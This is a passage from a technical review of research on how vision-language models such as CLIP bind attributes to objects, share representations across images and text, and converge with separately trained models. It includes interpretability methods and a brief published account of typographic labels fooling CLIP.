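Each object vector must therefore contain something specific to the combination of colour and shape. To test whether this combination-specific part follows a rule, the researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted embeddings mostly had the right colours and shapes, with accuracy above 80% once the training data covered more than 30% of the objects. For images, they had the right combinations less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to encode each combination in its own way. Two encoders that do this have no shared rule for encoding a new combination.

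Dual encoders can do better. Uselis and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on synthetic scenes, and with enough variety in the training data, the models recognized unseen combinations almost perfectly. With 400 possible objects, training had to include about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share included in training increased from 30% to 40%. The successful models combined features by something close to multiplication. The product of "red" and "cube" differs from that of "blue" and "cube", so multiplying preserves which color belongs to which object, information that adding the features loses.

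Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured binding in bits instead of accuracy. With $O$ for the list of objects present and $Z$ for the network's representation, the share of the uncertainty about $O$ that $Z$ removes is

$$\beta = \frac{I(O;Z)}{H(O)} = 1 - \frac{H(O \mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

In the Vision Transformers tested, the summary vector for the whole image held less than half of the information about which attribute belongs to which object, while the vectors for the individual patches together held nearly all of it. Koishigarina's higher scores came from an easier task, identifying the colour of one named object in a scene of two. In more crowded scenes, the image encoder causes part of the failure by losing information when it compresses many patch vectors into one.

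### Why training leaves binding out

CLIP has little reason to align the two encoders' information about binding. Lo proved a limit on how much binding can reduce a contrastive loss. He compared an arbitrary scoring model with a version of it that gives the same score to all captions containing the same words. In a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image, the advantage of the original is at most

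$$(\pi + \pi')\ln 2 + \text{a small remainder}$$

where $\pi$ is the rate at which the wrong caption is a deliberate swap and $\pi'$ the rate at which it has the same words by accident. The remainder is tiny if the model easily rejects captions with other words. If one wrong caption in 10,000 is a swap, binding can lower the loss by about 0.00007 nats. Systematically preferring the swapped caption would cost little more, which may be why some models score below chance.

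CLIP's embeddings are large enough in principle to pass a swap test, since Lo showed that vectors satisfying all of the test's requirements exist even in smaller spaces. A text encoder must also keep paraphrases close together, which limits how far apart it can place two captions with the same words, but 18 encoders in use had only 25 to 35% of the separation this limit allows.

Attributes may be harder to match to objects in nested descriptions. Lo analysed codes that pool $b$ parts into one vector at each of $D$ levels, and found that a swap at the bottom level changes the final vector's cosine by $2b^{-D}$. With two parts per level, the change is 1 for one level, 0.5 for two and 0.25 for three. At CLIP's 512 dimensions, noise would hide swaps more than about two levels down. The result covers only encoders that build codes this way.

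CLIP compares each image with thousands of wrong captions, so a large batch might include enough captions that swap attributes by chance to teach the model binding. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, tested this with small CLIP models and pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and three other attributes. To make one version of the data realistic, they examined 100 captioned web images. Models trained on that version bound colours correctly 50.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Increasing both batch size and embedding size raised this to only 54.7%, although binding of rotation reached 74.0%.

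Better captions helped far more. When every picture and every caption included both digits, with about 3.5 attributes for each and no digit standing out, colour binding rose to 94.7% in the small model. In the larger model, trained with larger batches, binding was above 98% for all six attributes. On the realistic data, NegCLIP's method of adding swapped captions reached 77.1% for colour, which made up only part of the difference.

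The number of attributes had a less obvious effect. If there are too few, captions rarely mention two colours that a model could mix up, and if there are too many, a list of attributes is enough to identify the picture without binding. Gurung and colleagues suspect that the most important factor is salience, the tendency of people to describe whatever stands out. A model can match most such captions from the attributes of one object. Binding became very poor when more than 75% of the pictures had a salient digit, and over 90% of the 100 web images had a salient object. The size of the effect on web data is uncertain, because the digits are far simpler than photographs and the team represented salience by placing a digit in the centre.

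Schrodi and colleagues also conclude that CLIP attends more to objects than to attributes because of what captions mention. But among the models they compared, those with a weaker bias towards objects were no better at recognising attributes.

### Comparing parts instead of whole images

*Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) also proposed a way to change how CLIP compares images and captions without retraining it, by cutting the image into crops and the caption into phrases, then matching phrases to crops. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) tested the idea under tighter control in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*. For "a black cat and a white dog", the phrases are "black cat", "white dog" and the whole caption. CLIP embeds each phrase and each crop, and the score is the average similarity between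 each phrase and its best-matching crop.

The BISCOR-CTRL benchmark has pairs of rendered scenes that differ only in a swap of colour, size, material or quantity, and it uses Winoground's group score. CLIP's average rose from 1.4 to 24.9. The largest SigLIP 2 model's average rose from 4.8 to 56.4, and its colour score from 6.0 to 96.2. Scores for size and quantity stayed at about 20 or below for every model. Cropping may be a poor way to judge size, since a tight crop of a small sphere looks much like one of a large sphere.

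This experiment is weaker evidence about CLIP's embeddings than its scores make it appear. A crop that contains only the cat has no other object whose attributes could be confused with the cat's, so the cropping does most of the matching between attributes and objects. The experiment confirms that CLIP can recognise a black cat, which was not in doubt, and that comparing whole images with whole captions makes poor use of this ability.

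Another experiment by Miranda and colleagues gives more direct evidence of what the encoders retain. They kept the encoders frozen and trained a small transformer on ordinary COCO captions to compare patch vectors with word vectors. This raised CLIP's score on BISCOR-CTRL from 1.4 to 15.1, and that of a newer model, Perception Encoder, from 8.5 to 30.0. Retraining the encoders left CLIP at 1.9 or lower, and NegCLIP scored 1.8.

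The same small transformer scored 1.2 with CLIP when it received only the whole-image and whole-caption vectors. Training on swapped captions had raised its score on SugarCrepe's swaps from 63.3% to 68.8%, but the improvement did not carry over to the rendered scenes. This limits what one can conclude from Koishigarina's linear map, which also works on whole vectors. Such a correction may work mainly on scenes like those it was trained on, as one would expect if CLIP encodes each combination separately. The patch vectors seem more likely to contain binding information that generalizes to new scenes.

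### Models that answer in words

A generative vision-language model usually works from those patch vectors, so it can relate the word "cup" to one part of the image and "bowl" to another. According to Huang's measurements, the model receives nearly all the information it needs.

Testing whether it uses that information is harder than with CLIP. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* points out that Winoground does not suit these models well, since they produce text instead of a matching score. One substitute is the probability of each caption $c$ given the image $I$, but that mixes two things:

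$$\log p(c \mid I) = \log p(c) + \log\frac{p(c \mid I)}{p(c)}$$

The first term measures how plausible the caption is without any image, which is all a blind model can use. The second measures what the image adds. Researchers can estimate the first term by running the model again without the image, and then subtract it. Ge, Li and Qiu applied the same reasoning in their grey-image test.

Generative models do make binding errors that a missing image cannot explain. Huang and colleagues describe two results from 2024. In one, a model's descriptions of a scene became steadily less accurate as more objects in the scene shared features. In the other, a model asked to describe one cell of a grid puzzle reported "a triangle with an X inside", combining shapes from two neighbouring cells. Supplying the cells as separate images greatly reduced such errors.

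Some of these failures arise after the image encoder. LLaVA-1.5, an open 2023 model built on CLIP's image encoder, did poorly when searching for an object with a unique combination of features, although Koishigarina's linear classifier succeeded at this task using CLIP's embeddings. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on the task. Other errors begin in the encoder. Koishigarina and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tong and others, who found that CLIP's image encoder often misses fine details needed to tell objects apart.

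Models have changed a lot since then, so error rates from 2024 are a poor guide to those of 2026, but models still make this type of error. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models on images with several objects of the same class close together, such as people in different shirts, by asking for the colour of one. Because the colours of the neighbours are known, a wrong answer can be traced to the object it came from. The paper measures only colour errors and warns that rates for actions, materials or states may differ.

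The effects of cropping the image to the target, or of having the model identify the target before answering, varied from model to model. Neither is a full solution, and cropping can remove other objects that the model needs. To judge whether the blue bowl will push the red cup off the table, a model needs both objects in the image and has to keep track of which is which.

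## Looking inside networks: units, circuits and interventions

Some units in CLIP's image encoder respond to a photograph of a thing, a drawing of it and its written name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe one that responds to spiders, to Spider-Man and to a picture of the word "spider". They named such units multimodal neurons after cells in the human brain, such as one that neuroscientists reported in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to her written name.

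A unit like this is "multimodal" only in a narrow sense. Goh and colleagues studied the image encoder, which never receives a caption, so the words it responds to are those visible in an image, such as the writing on a sign. CLIP's training directly rewards agreement between the image and text encoders, so the team was less surprised by that agreement than by an image encoder that had learned to read.

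### Finding the neurons

The team worked mainly on the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized CLIP model. For each unit, they collected the dataset images that activated it most and the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures. They also used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to increase a unit's activation. Then they judged by eye what these images had in common. Of 50 sampled units, 76% had a clear meaning and 18% responded to several unrelated things. The team could not interpret the other 6%.

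The most activating images show only the extreme of a unit's behaviour. Goh and colleagues therefore labelled about 650 images that activated a unit associated with Donald Trump to different degrees. When activation was above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The unit also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence, so they compare these units more to topics in a language model than to detectors for one person.

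Single units are also an incomplete guide to what CLIP encodes. It represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units rather than a dedicated one. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that the team found no San Francisco unit, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there.

### When a label overrides the object

When a unit responds to both a thing and its written name, people can use writing to fool the network. Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on everyday objects and found that the labels often changed CLIP's classification. They then printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, altering 7 to 8% of the pixels, and counted how often CLIP's top answer changed to the target class.

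| Printed text | Intended wrong answer | Success |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The last two rows are evidence of some abstraction. One unit responds to piggy banks, to dollar signs, and to the words "price" and "cheap". Dollar signs do not name a piggy bank, and "meow" does not name a cat, so CLIP must have linked the writing to related things.

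Other results show spelling and meaning mixed together. Among pictures of words, the nearest neighbours of "Jesus" included "Christ" and "Bible", but those of "France" included "Francis" as well as "Paris". One unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

CLIP has abstracted a topic, which doesn't separate a thing from its name. An apple with a label reading "iPod" is both an apple and a piece of writing, and a model that understood the scene would represent both. CLIP may well retain some of the difference, since the same layer has units for spelling patterns such as "-ing", but it still misclassifies the apple. People have a milder form of this problem, the Stroop effect, in which they are slower and less accurate at naming a colour when the word written on it names another colour. CLIP can't take longer over a hard case, and its error rate on the same test was very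 high.

Training on web captions rewards CLIP for recognizing text in images. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on almost 2 billion images from the LAION collection. About 55% of the images contained text, and 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near matches. When a caption repeats the title on a photographed book cover, CLIP can match the image to the caption by the title alone.

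Lin and colleagues then painted over the text in images and measured the cosine similarity between each image and its caption with OpenAI's CLIP. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326, so damage to the image explains little of the fall. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a further drop of 0.029 cuts a caption's odds against a fixed alternative by a factor of $e^{0.029/0.01}$, or about 18. For some images, however, the similarity rose, because the text had been a distraction.

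LAION's builders used CLIP's own scores to choose the image-caption pairs, so CLIP's preference for text probably raised the share of captions that repeat the text in the image. The LAION figures can't be applied to the private data that OpenAI used. But the team also trained new CLIP models on different subsets of LAION, and those trained on such captions became good at spotting text and lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks. Label override remains a research problem, with defences proposed in *Dyslexify* (2025) and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026).

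### Why researchers change the activations

Painting over text in an image can show that the text affects the model's output, but not which units carry that effect. A unit that is active for both a photograph of a falling cup and the sentence "the cup fell" may encode only "cup", or later layers may not use it. Researchers therefore edit the activations and check how the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT.

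A common method, activation patching, copies part of one run into another. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a version for models that take in sound. The model answers a question once with the original recording and once with silence in its place. The researchers copy a hidden state $h$, the vector for one token at one layer, from the first run into the second. If $S$ is the score of the right answer, the effect is

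$$\text{effect} = S(\text{silent run with } h \text{ from the original}) - S(\text{silent run})$$

A large effect means that $h$ carried information about the sound and that later layers could use it. Deleting $h$ from the original run tests whether the network needs it. Neither test is conclusive, because a network may have a backup for what the researchers delete, and an inserted vector may have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

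In a simple intervention of this kind, Goh and colleagues raised the activation of a unit associated with an emotion while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score of the matching emotion word rose. They had chosen the units by their weights, though, so the experiment mostly confirmed an effect that could already be calculated from those weights.

Researchers can examine whether a text-generating model processes images with the parts of the network that originally served language. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) identified units in a text-only transformer that respond to particular image features once the network receives visual input. These units then make related words more likely as the next token.

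### A shared space for content

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that a language model represents inputs with similar meanings close together in its intermediate layers, whatever their language or modality. The name comes from a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from the different senses. For an image $x$, its caption $c$ and an unrelated caption $c'$, the hypothesis predicts that their hidden states $M$ satisfy

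$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(x), M(c)\big) > \mathrm{sim}\big(M(x), M(c')\big)$$

This held on average across 1,000 captioned photographs in both LLaVA and Chameleon. Unlike CLIP's training, theirs does not directly reward such similarity. The condition is weak, since images and texts can meet it while occupying separate regions, as they do in CLIP.

The team also used the logit lens, which applies the network's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to find the words closest to it. When LLaVA processed images of a single colour, the closest word in the vocabulary was the colour's name for at most about 20% of patches, which is still far above chance.

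For the intervention, Wu and colleagues gave Chameleon images with two colours. From a chosen layer onward, they replaced the hidden states of one colour's patches with the output vector for a new colour's name minus the output vector for the old colour's name. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained. An attempt succeeded only if the model named both the new colour and the unchanged one, which ruled out cases where the inserted word took over the whole answer. At the best layer, more than 80% of 48 attempts succeeded.

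The experiment shows that Chameleon can use a word's vector in place of an image patch. It doesn't quite show that the model ordinarily turns a red patch into something like the word "red", because the replacement continued through all the later layers. The task was also easy. Chameleon couldn't name a flag with the two colours even without an intervention.

A test with sound is more convincing. The team played 1,000 animal sounds to SALMONN, an audio-language model, and asked whether each animal was a mammal. At layer 13 they added a vector that pointed from the real animal's name toward another's, such as from "dog" to "duck". The probability of "yes" fell when the new animal was not a mammal and rose when it was. The new animal's name is never the answer to this question, so the model had to combine it with knowledge about animals.

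### A shared code for the task

Wu's experiments concern what an image or a sound contains. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, asked how a model represents the task it has to perform. They gave a model five written examples of a task, such as "persimmon: orange" for naming a food's colour, and recorded the hidden state at the point where the next answer would begin. They then copied this hidden state, called a task vector, into the same layer and position of a second run, in which the model received an image of a food and no indication of the task.

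The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including naming a country's capital and an animal's young. Guessing the most common answer in the examples scored 0.14, and giving a model an image with no task information scored 0.01 or less. LLaVA can't work from several example images.

| Model | Written examples in the prompt | Vector from written examples | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples |
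|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Idefics2 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

A single vector from text worked better than putting the written examples before the image. With the examples in the prompt, the models often described the image or repeated the input. They had encoded the task but failed to apply it to the image, much as CLIP encodes bindings that its matching score doesn't use.

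LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 were built from text-only language models. Task vectors from those original models also worked on images, with accuracies of 0.37 and 0.52. The shared representation of tasks therefore seems to come from language training and to have persisted when the models learned to process images.

The results varied between tasks. When given a task vector from text, Idefics2 named an animal's young correctly 62% of the time, while the other two models did no better than guessing. A shared task vector is also weak evidence of how a model represents the food in the picture. On a map of the hidden states, task vectors grouped by task, but at the same layer the vectors for images and texts remained separate.

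### Separate parts for the same job

A representation can be shared even if different parts of the network produce it. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the parts that three models, Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B, use for text and image versions of five tasks. In the counting task, for instance, the model has to count the bananas in either a written list of objects or a picture of them. The other tasks are arithmetic, locating coloured objects, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene.

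For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that is enough to perform it. They estimated how much the answer would change if each component's activation came from a different prompt, then kept the most important components. To check a circuit, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with those from a prompt that has another answer. Let $D$ be the score of the right answer minus that of the other answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

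$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}$$

where $D_{\text{none}}$ is the value when every component is replaced. If the full model has a $D$ of 4, the fully replaced one −4 and the circuit 2.4, then $F$ is 6.4/8, or 0.8. Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8.

The circuits for text and images shared only 18% of their components on average, after a correction for chance. The overlap was close to zero where the models process the picture or list, 12% where they process the question, and 38% at the last token, where they produce the answer. The 12% is surprisingly low because the question is the same text in both versions.

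The measure exaggerates the separation when circuits differ in size. Text circuits contained 7% of the components on average and image circuits 15%, so a text circuit lying entirely inside an image circuit would have an overlap of only 7/15, or 47%, before the correction.

Different components can still do the same job, so the team tested this by swapping parts of circuits. While a model worked on the image version, they kept active the components that had processed the question in the text version, and vice versa. Faithfulness stayed high, as it did when they swapped the components that produce the answer. Swapping the components that process the picture or list lowered faithfulness to the level found with random components.

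All three models generally did better on text than on images, and Nikankin and colleagues found a possible reason in the circuits. The hidden states of image tokens become more similar to those of the matching text from layer to layer, but much of this happens after information from the image has moved to the question tokens. The researchers therefore ran each image prompt twice and inserted the image tokens' late hidden states from the first run into earlier layers of the second. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text.

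The same procedure on text prompts gave a smaller gain in about 79% of cases, so extra computation is unlikely to be the main source of the improvement. The gain ranged from 17.8 points for Pixtral on judging mood to at most 2.4 points for any model on recalling facts. The team chose the best pair of layers from many, which may somewhat overstate the gain to expect in practice.

### How the results fit together

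The studies seem to disagree about whether images and text share anything because they measure different things. A hidden state is the sum of what many components add to it. Suppose that two components add (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the written word "cup", and two others each add (0.5, 0.5) for a picture of a cup. Both sums are (1, 1), so a comparison of hidden states would show a perfect match even though a comparison of components would show no overlap.

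Depth and position account for much of the rest. Image tokens enter the language model in a different form from word tokens, and mostly separate components process the two. Over the following layers, the representations of matching images and texts become more similar. Wu's condition can hold well before that process ends, because it requires only that the right caption be closer than a wrong one. At the last token, the network has to produce a word whether the input was an image or text. Luo found shared task vectors there, and Nikankin found the greatest overlap at the same position. The exact layers probably differ, since the three teams mostly studied different models.

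For colours, animals and simple tasks, these models convert images and text into representations that later layers can use in the same way. Images and text usually reach those representations through separate pathways. None of the three studies tested an event such as a fall, where the model would need to represent a change as well as the objects involved.

### Tracing features in newer models

A hidden state mixes many concepts, so researchers have recently tried to break it into separate features. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 3 4B in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*. They trained approximate replacements, called transcoders, for one type of sublayer throughout the model. Each transcoder's output is a sum of at most 48 active features from a large set. The researchers traced how features affect one another and the answer, and people then grouped related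 features into circuits.

Features that encode both how something looks and what it means appeared only in the higher layers. This agrees with Nikankin's finding that representations of images and text become more similar late in the network. Visually similar features also tended to be active together, which suggests that the language model keeps a distinctly visual space alongside the shared one.

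To test a circuit, Yang and colleagues changed the activation of a feature from $z$ to a chosen value $v$, which changes the hidden state by

$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\,d$$

where $d$ is the direction that the feature writes to. They also transplanted parts of one circuit into another. They report that these interventions confirm the circuits' causal role, but they judged the changes in the predictions by inspection. The experiments also ran on the model with transcoders, so they apply to the original only as far as the approximation is good.

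*Through the LENS* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether images and text share representations. It divides the space of hidden states into regions that contain both image and text activations, then moves the hidden states of image tokens, text tokens or both toward the centre of a region. If a region encodes "falling" for both modalities, moving either kind of token toward it should change the model's answer in the same way.

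Interventions can fail for reasons unrelated to sharing. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found different steering patterns for different kinds of visual concept, and signs that the models compensate for some changes. If another part of the network makes up for a deleted feature, the answer may stay the same even though the network normally uses that feature. The evidence for this compensation is indirect, because it comes from the models' behaviour. The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, which may not hold for very abstract concepts.

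Training on images may change how a model handles questions that contain no image. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) intervened on directions in the hidden states during text-only tasks, including spatial puzzles. It concludes that multimodal training reshapes reasoning inside the language model itself, by an amount that depends on the architecture. The right directions were difficult to find, and in Chameleon 30B, directions constructed without real images could miss the ones that mattered. The interventions test whether the models need these directions, but they do not show whether a model that reads about a cup on a table builds anything like a picture of the scene.

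## Comparing models trained separately on images and on text

CLIP, LLaVA and Chameleon all trained on images together with text, so anything their image and text representations share could come from that pairing. A harder test compares a network trained only on images with one trained only on text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks like these, trained on different data and for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. In the hypothesis, photographs and captions are like two sets of shadows cast by the same objects, and a good enough model of either set would recover those objects.

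### Why separate models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell cups from bookshelves can use almost any difference between them, but one that must also count cups and judge their distance has fewer options. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to come close to it. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size, which would keep large networks from fitting the same data in different and needlessly complicated ways.

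They also prove convergence for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. Each modality records every event without loss, so every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, its best embedding $f$ satisfies

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

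where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur within the same stretch of time and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. If a cup at a table's edge and a broken cup occur near each other four times as often as unrelated events would, it equals log 4, or about 1.39. For unrelated events it is zero. These numbers are the same for pictures and sentences, because both correspond one to one with the events, so a learner trained on pictures and a learner trained on sentences arrive at the same pattern of similarities.

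Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions lose information. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description may not convey what a total eclipse looks like. But even in the idealised world, the shared pattern would not amount to a model that predicts how a state changes. Pointwise mutual information is symmetric, so it can show that cups at the edge and broken cups tend to occur together, but not which comes first. It also contains no actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that the hypothesis remains largely untested on models that predict the effects of actions.

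### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether each item had the same neighbours in both spaces. Suppose the vision model gives image $i$ the vector $a_i$ and the language model gives its caption the vector $b_i$. Let $N_k^a(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to $i$ among the image vectors and $N_k^b(i)$ the $k$ closest among the caption vectors. The mutual nearest-neighbour alignment of the two models over $n$ items is

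$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^a(i)\cap N_k^b(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that every item has the same $k$ neighbours in both spaces.

DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and the language model OpenLLaMA have an alignment score of 0.135 at $k = 10$. On average, 1.35 of an image's ten nearest neighbours are also among its caption's ten nearest. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01. The overlap is therefore about 14 times what chance would produce, but the models still disagree on more than eight neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues, whose own scores reached 0.16, left open whether such a score reflects strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with most of the differences unexplained.

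"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" puts more weight on the trend. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models, and better vision models also matched language models more closely. More detailed captions also raised the score. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while the weak ones differed from one another.

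### From a thousand items to 15 million

Two models can agree on an item's neighbours because there are few to choose from. If a collection of 1,024 items contains only a handful of cars, a photograph of a car and its caption will both have those few cars as neighbours. In a much larger collection, the vision model may match the photograph to a car in the same pose while the language model matches the caption to one about the same make of car, so the neighbours differ even though both are sensible.

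Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarging the pool of possible neighbours. With 15 million web images and captions in the pool, the score at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. At $k = 1$ it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches that remained in large pools were near-duplicates that the team's filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed far more in the same enlarged pools, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62. In smaller experiments on text with video and text with sound, the score also fell as the pool grew.

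The trend for stronger language models to agree more with DINOv2 also weakened, and it disappeared at $k = 10$ in a pool of a million items. Koepke and colleagues also went back to the original 1,024 items and tested 55 language models, many of them newer than Huh's. When they measured strength by scores on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the newer models' alignment with DINOv2 levelled off. The line fitted to Huh's models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' own average did. The trend partly continued when they measured strength by how well the models predicted text or completed everyday descriptions. The levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the experiment did not pair the stronger language models with stronger vision models, so the use of an older vision model may partly limit the score.

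Another experiment dropped the assumption that each image has exactly one caption. It used photographs with 11 generated captions each, and prompts with 12 generated images each. The score fell as the number of captions or images grew, even when any caption of the right photograph counted as a match. The drop reflects the measure more than the models, because with 12 images per prompt, an image's nearest neighbours are mostly other images of the same prompt, while the prompt has only other prompts for neighbours. The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues merged the duplicates and let $k$ vary with the density of the items, and they present the result as a limitation of the test.

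### Whether a fixed $k$ is too strict

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that keeping $k$ fixed in a larger pool demands agreement on much finer distinctions, since ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but the nearest 0.00007% of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge this. When they increased $k$ with the pool so that they always compared the nearest 1%, the score stayed stable, and the trend with stronger language models returned in the pool of a million items.

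Relative to chance, agreement even rises. A score of 0.008 among 15 million items is about 12,000 times the chance level. (The paper gives a factor of about 800, which matches the chance level for one million items.) The fall from 0.135 to 0.008 therefore means that the original test measured broad similarity, which is a poor guide to agreement on details, and not that the models have less in common than Huh and colleagues measured.

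The stricter test alone can't explain the fall, because pairs of models of the same modality were tested on the same pool and still scored much higher. But those pairs had an advantage. Two vision models, for example, receive identical pixels, whereas captions leave out details such as the angle of a cup's handle. To measure how much this matters, Koepke and colleagues had Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between images and text rose until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then leveled off well below the agreement between two vision models.

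Detail missing from the text descriptions therefore accounts for some of the gap. Koepke and colleagues attribute the rest to vision and language models arranging items differently within the broad categories they share. The researchers cannot completely separate the two causes, because even a 500-word description omits much of a photograph.

They used two further measures to test what is shared. Representational similarity analysis ranks the distances between all pairs of items in each space and correlates the rankings. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) mostly reflects the few directions along which the items vary most. An image model and a text model scored 83 to 92% as high as two similar vision models on CKA, but only 51 to 58% as high on representational similarity analysis. When the researchers kept only the three main directions of each space, the rank correlation was 0.75, and it fell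 to 0.55 as they restored the others. Those other directions are not noise, because language models from different families agreed closely on the order of items within a class.

The results by class fit the paper's interpretation less well. Within ImageNet's classes, image-text agreement was 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision models. For class averages, the image-text correlation was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 correlation for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the agreement between vision models, images and text therefore agree about as closely within categories as between them. The evidence better supports agreement on a few main dimensions and disagreement on the many smaller ones than a clean division between categories and their contents.

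### Correcting for chance and for architecture

Some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when there is nothing to find. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe two ways this happens. CKA depends on the covariance between the two sets of vectors. For unrelated random vectors with $d_x$ and $d_y$ dimensions, the expected squared size of the covariance matrix $C$ is

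$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|^2 = \frac{d_x\, d_y}{n-1}$$

so wider models appear more alike unless the number of items $n$ is much larger than the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers, and hence more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that images no longer line up with their captions, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles give a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated models would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

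$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

for a measure whose maximum is 1. A score of 0.135 with a threshold of 0.02 would become 0.117.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same type of data as Huh. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them, a weaker claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so "near" again means the nearest 1%. Together with Koepke's results, this supports a real but coarse resemblance between image and text representations, though 1,024 items are too few to show whether it extends to fine detail.

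Model size causes a similar problem in comparisons with the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and found that larger language models tend to match brain activity better. In one of these studies, however, the advantage shrank or reversed after a correction for the number of dimensions.

Shuffling controls for chance similarity, but not for similarity that comes from the networks' design or the form of the inputs. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models with randomly initialised versions of the same models on 800 reasoning problems. The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones, both by CKA (0.864 against 0.612) and by mutual nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435, where chance is below 0.01).

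Untrained networks may have similar representations because a random transformer still gives similar vectors to prompts with similar wording or format. Training then makes the networks less similar as each learns its own way of using the input. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from architecture. The size of the difference is uncertain, because most of the paper's other CKA values for trained models lie between 0.83 and 0.94, and the paper doesn't explain why this one is so much lower.

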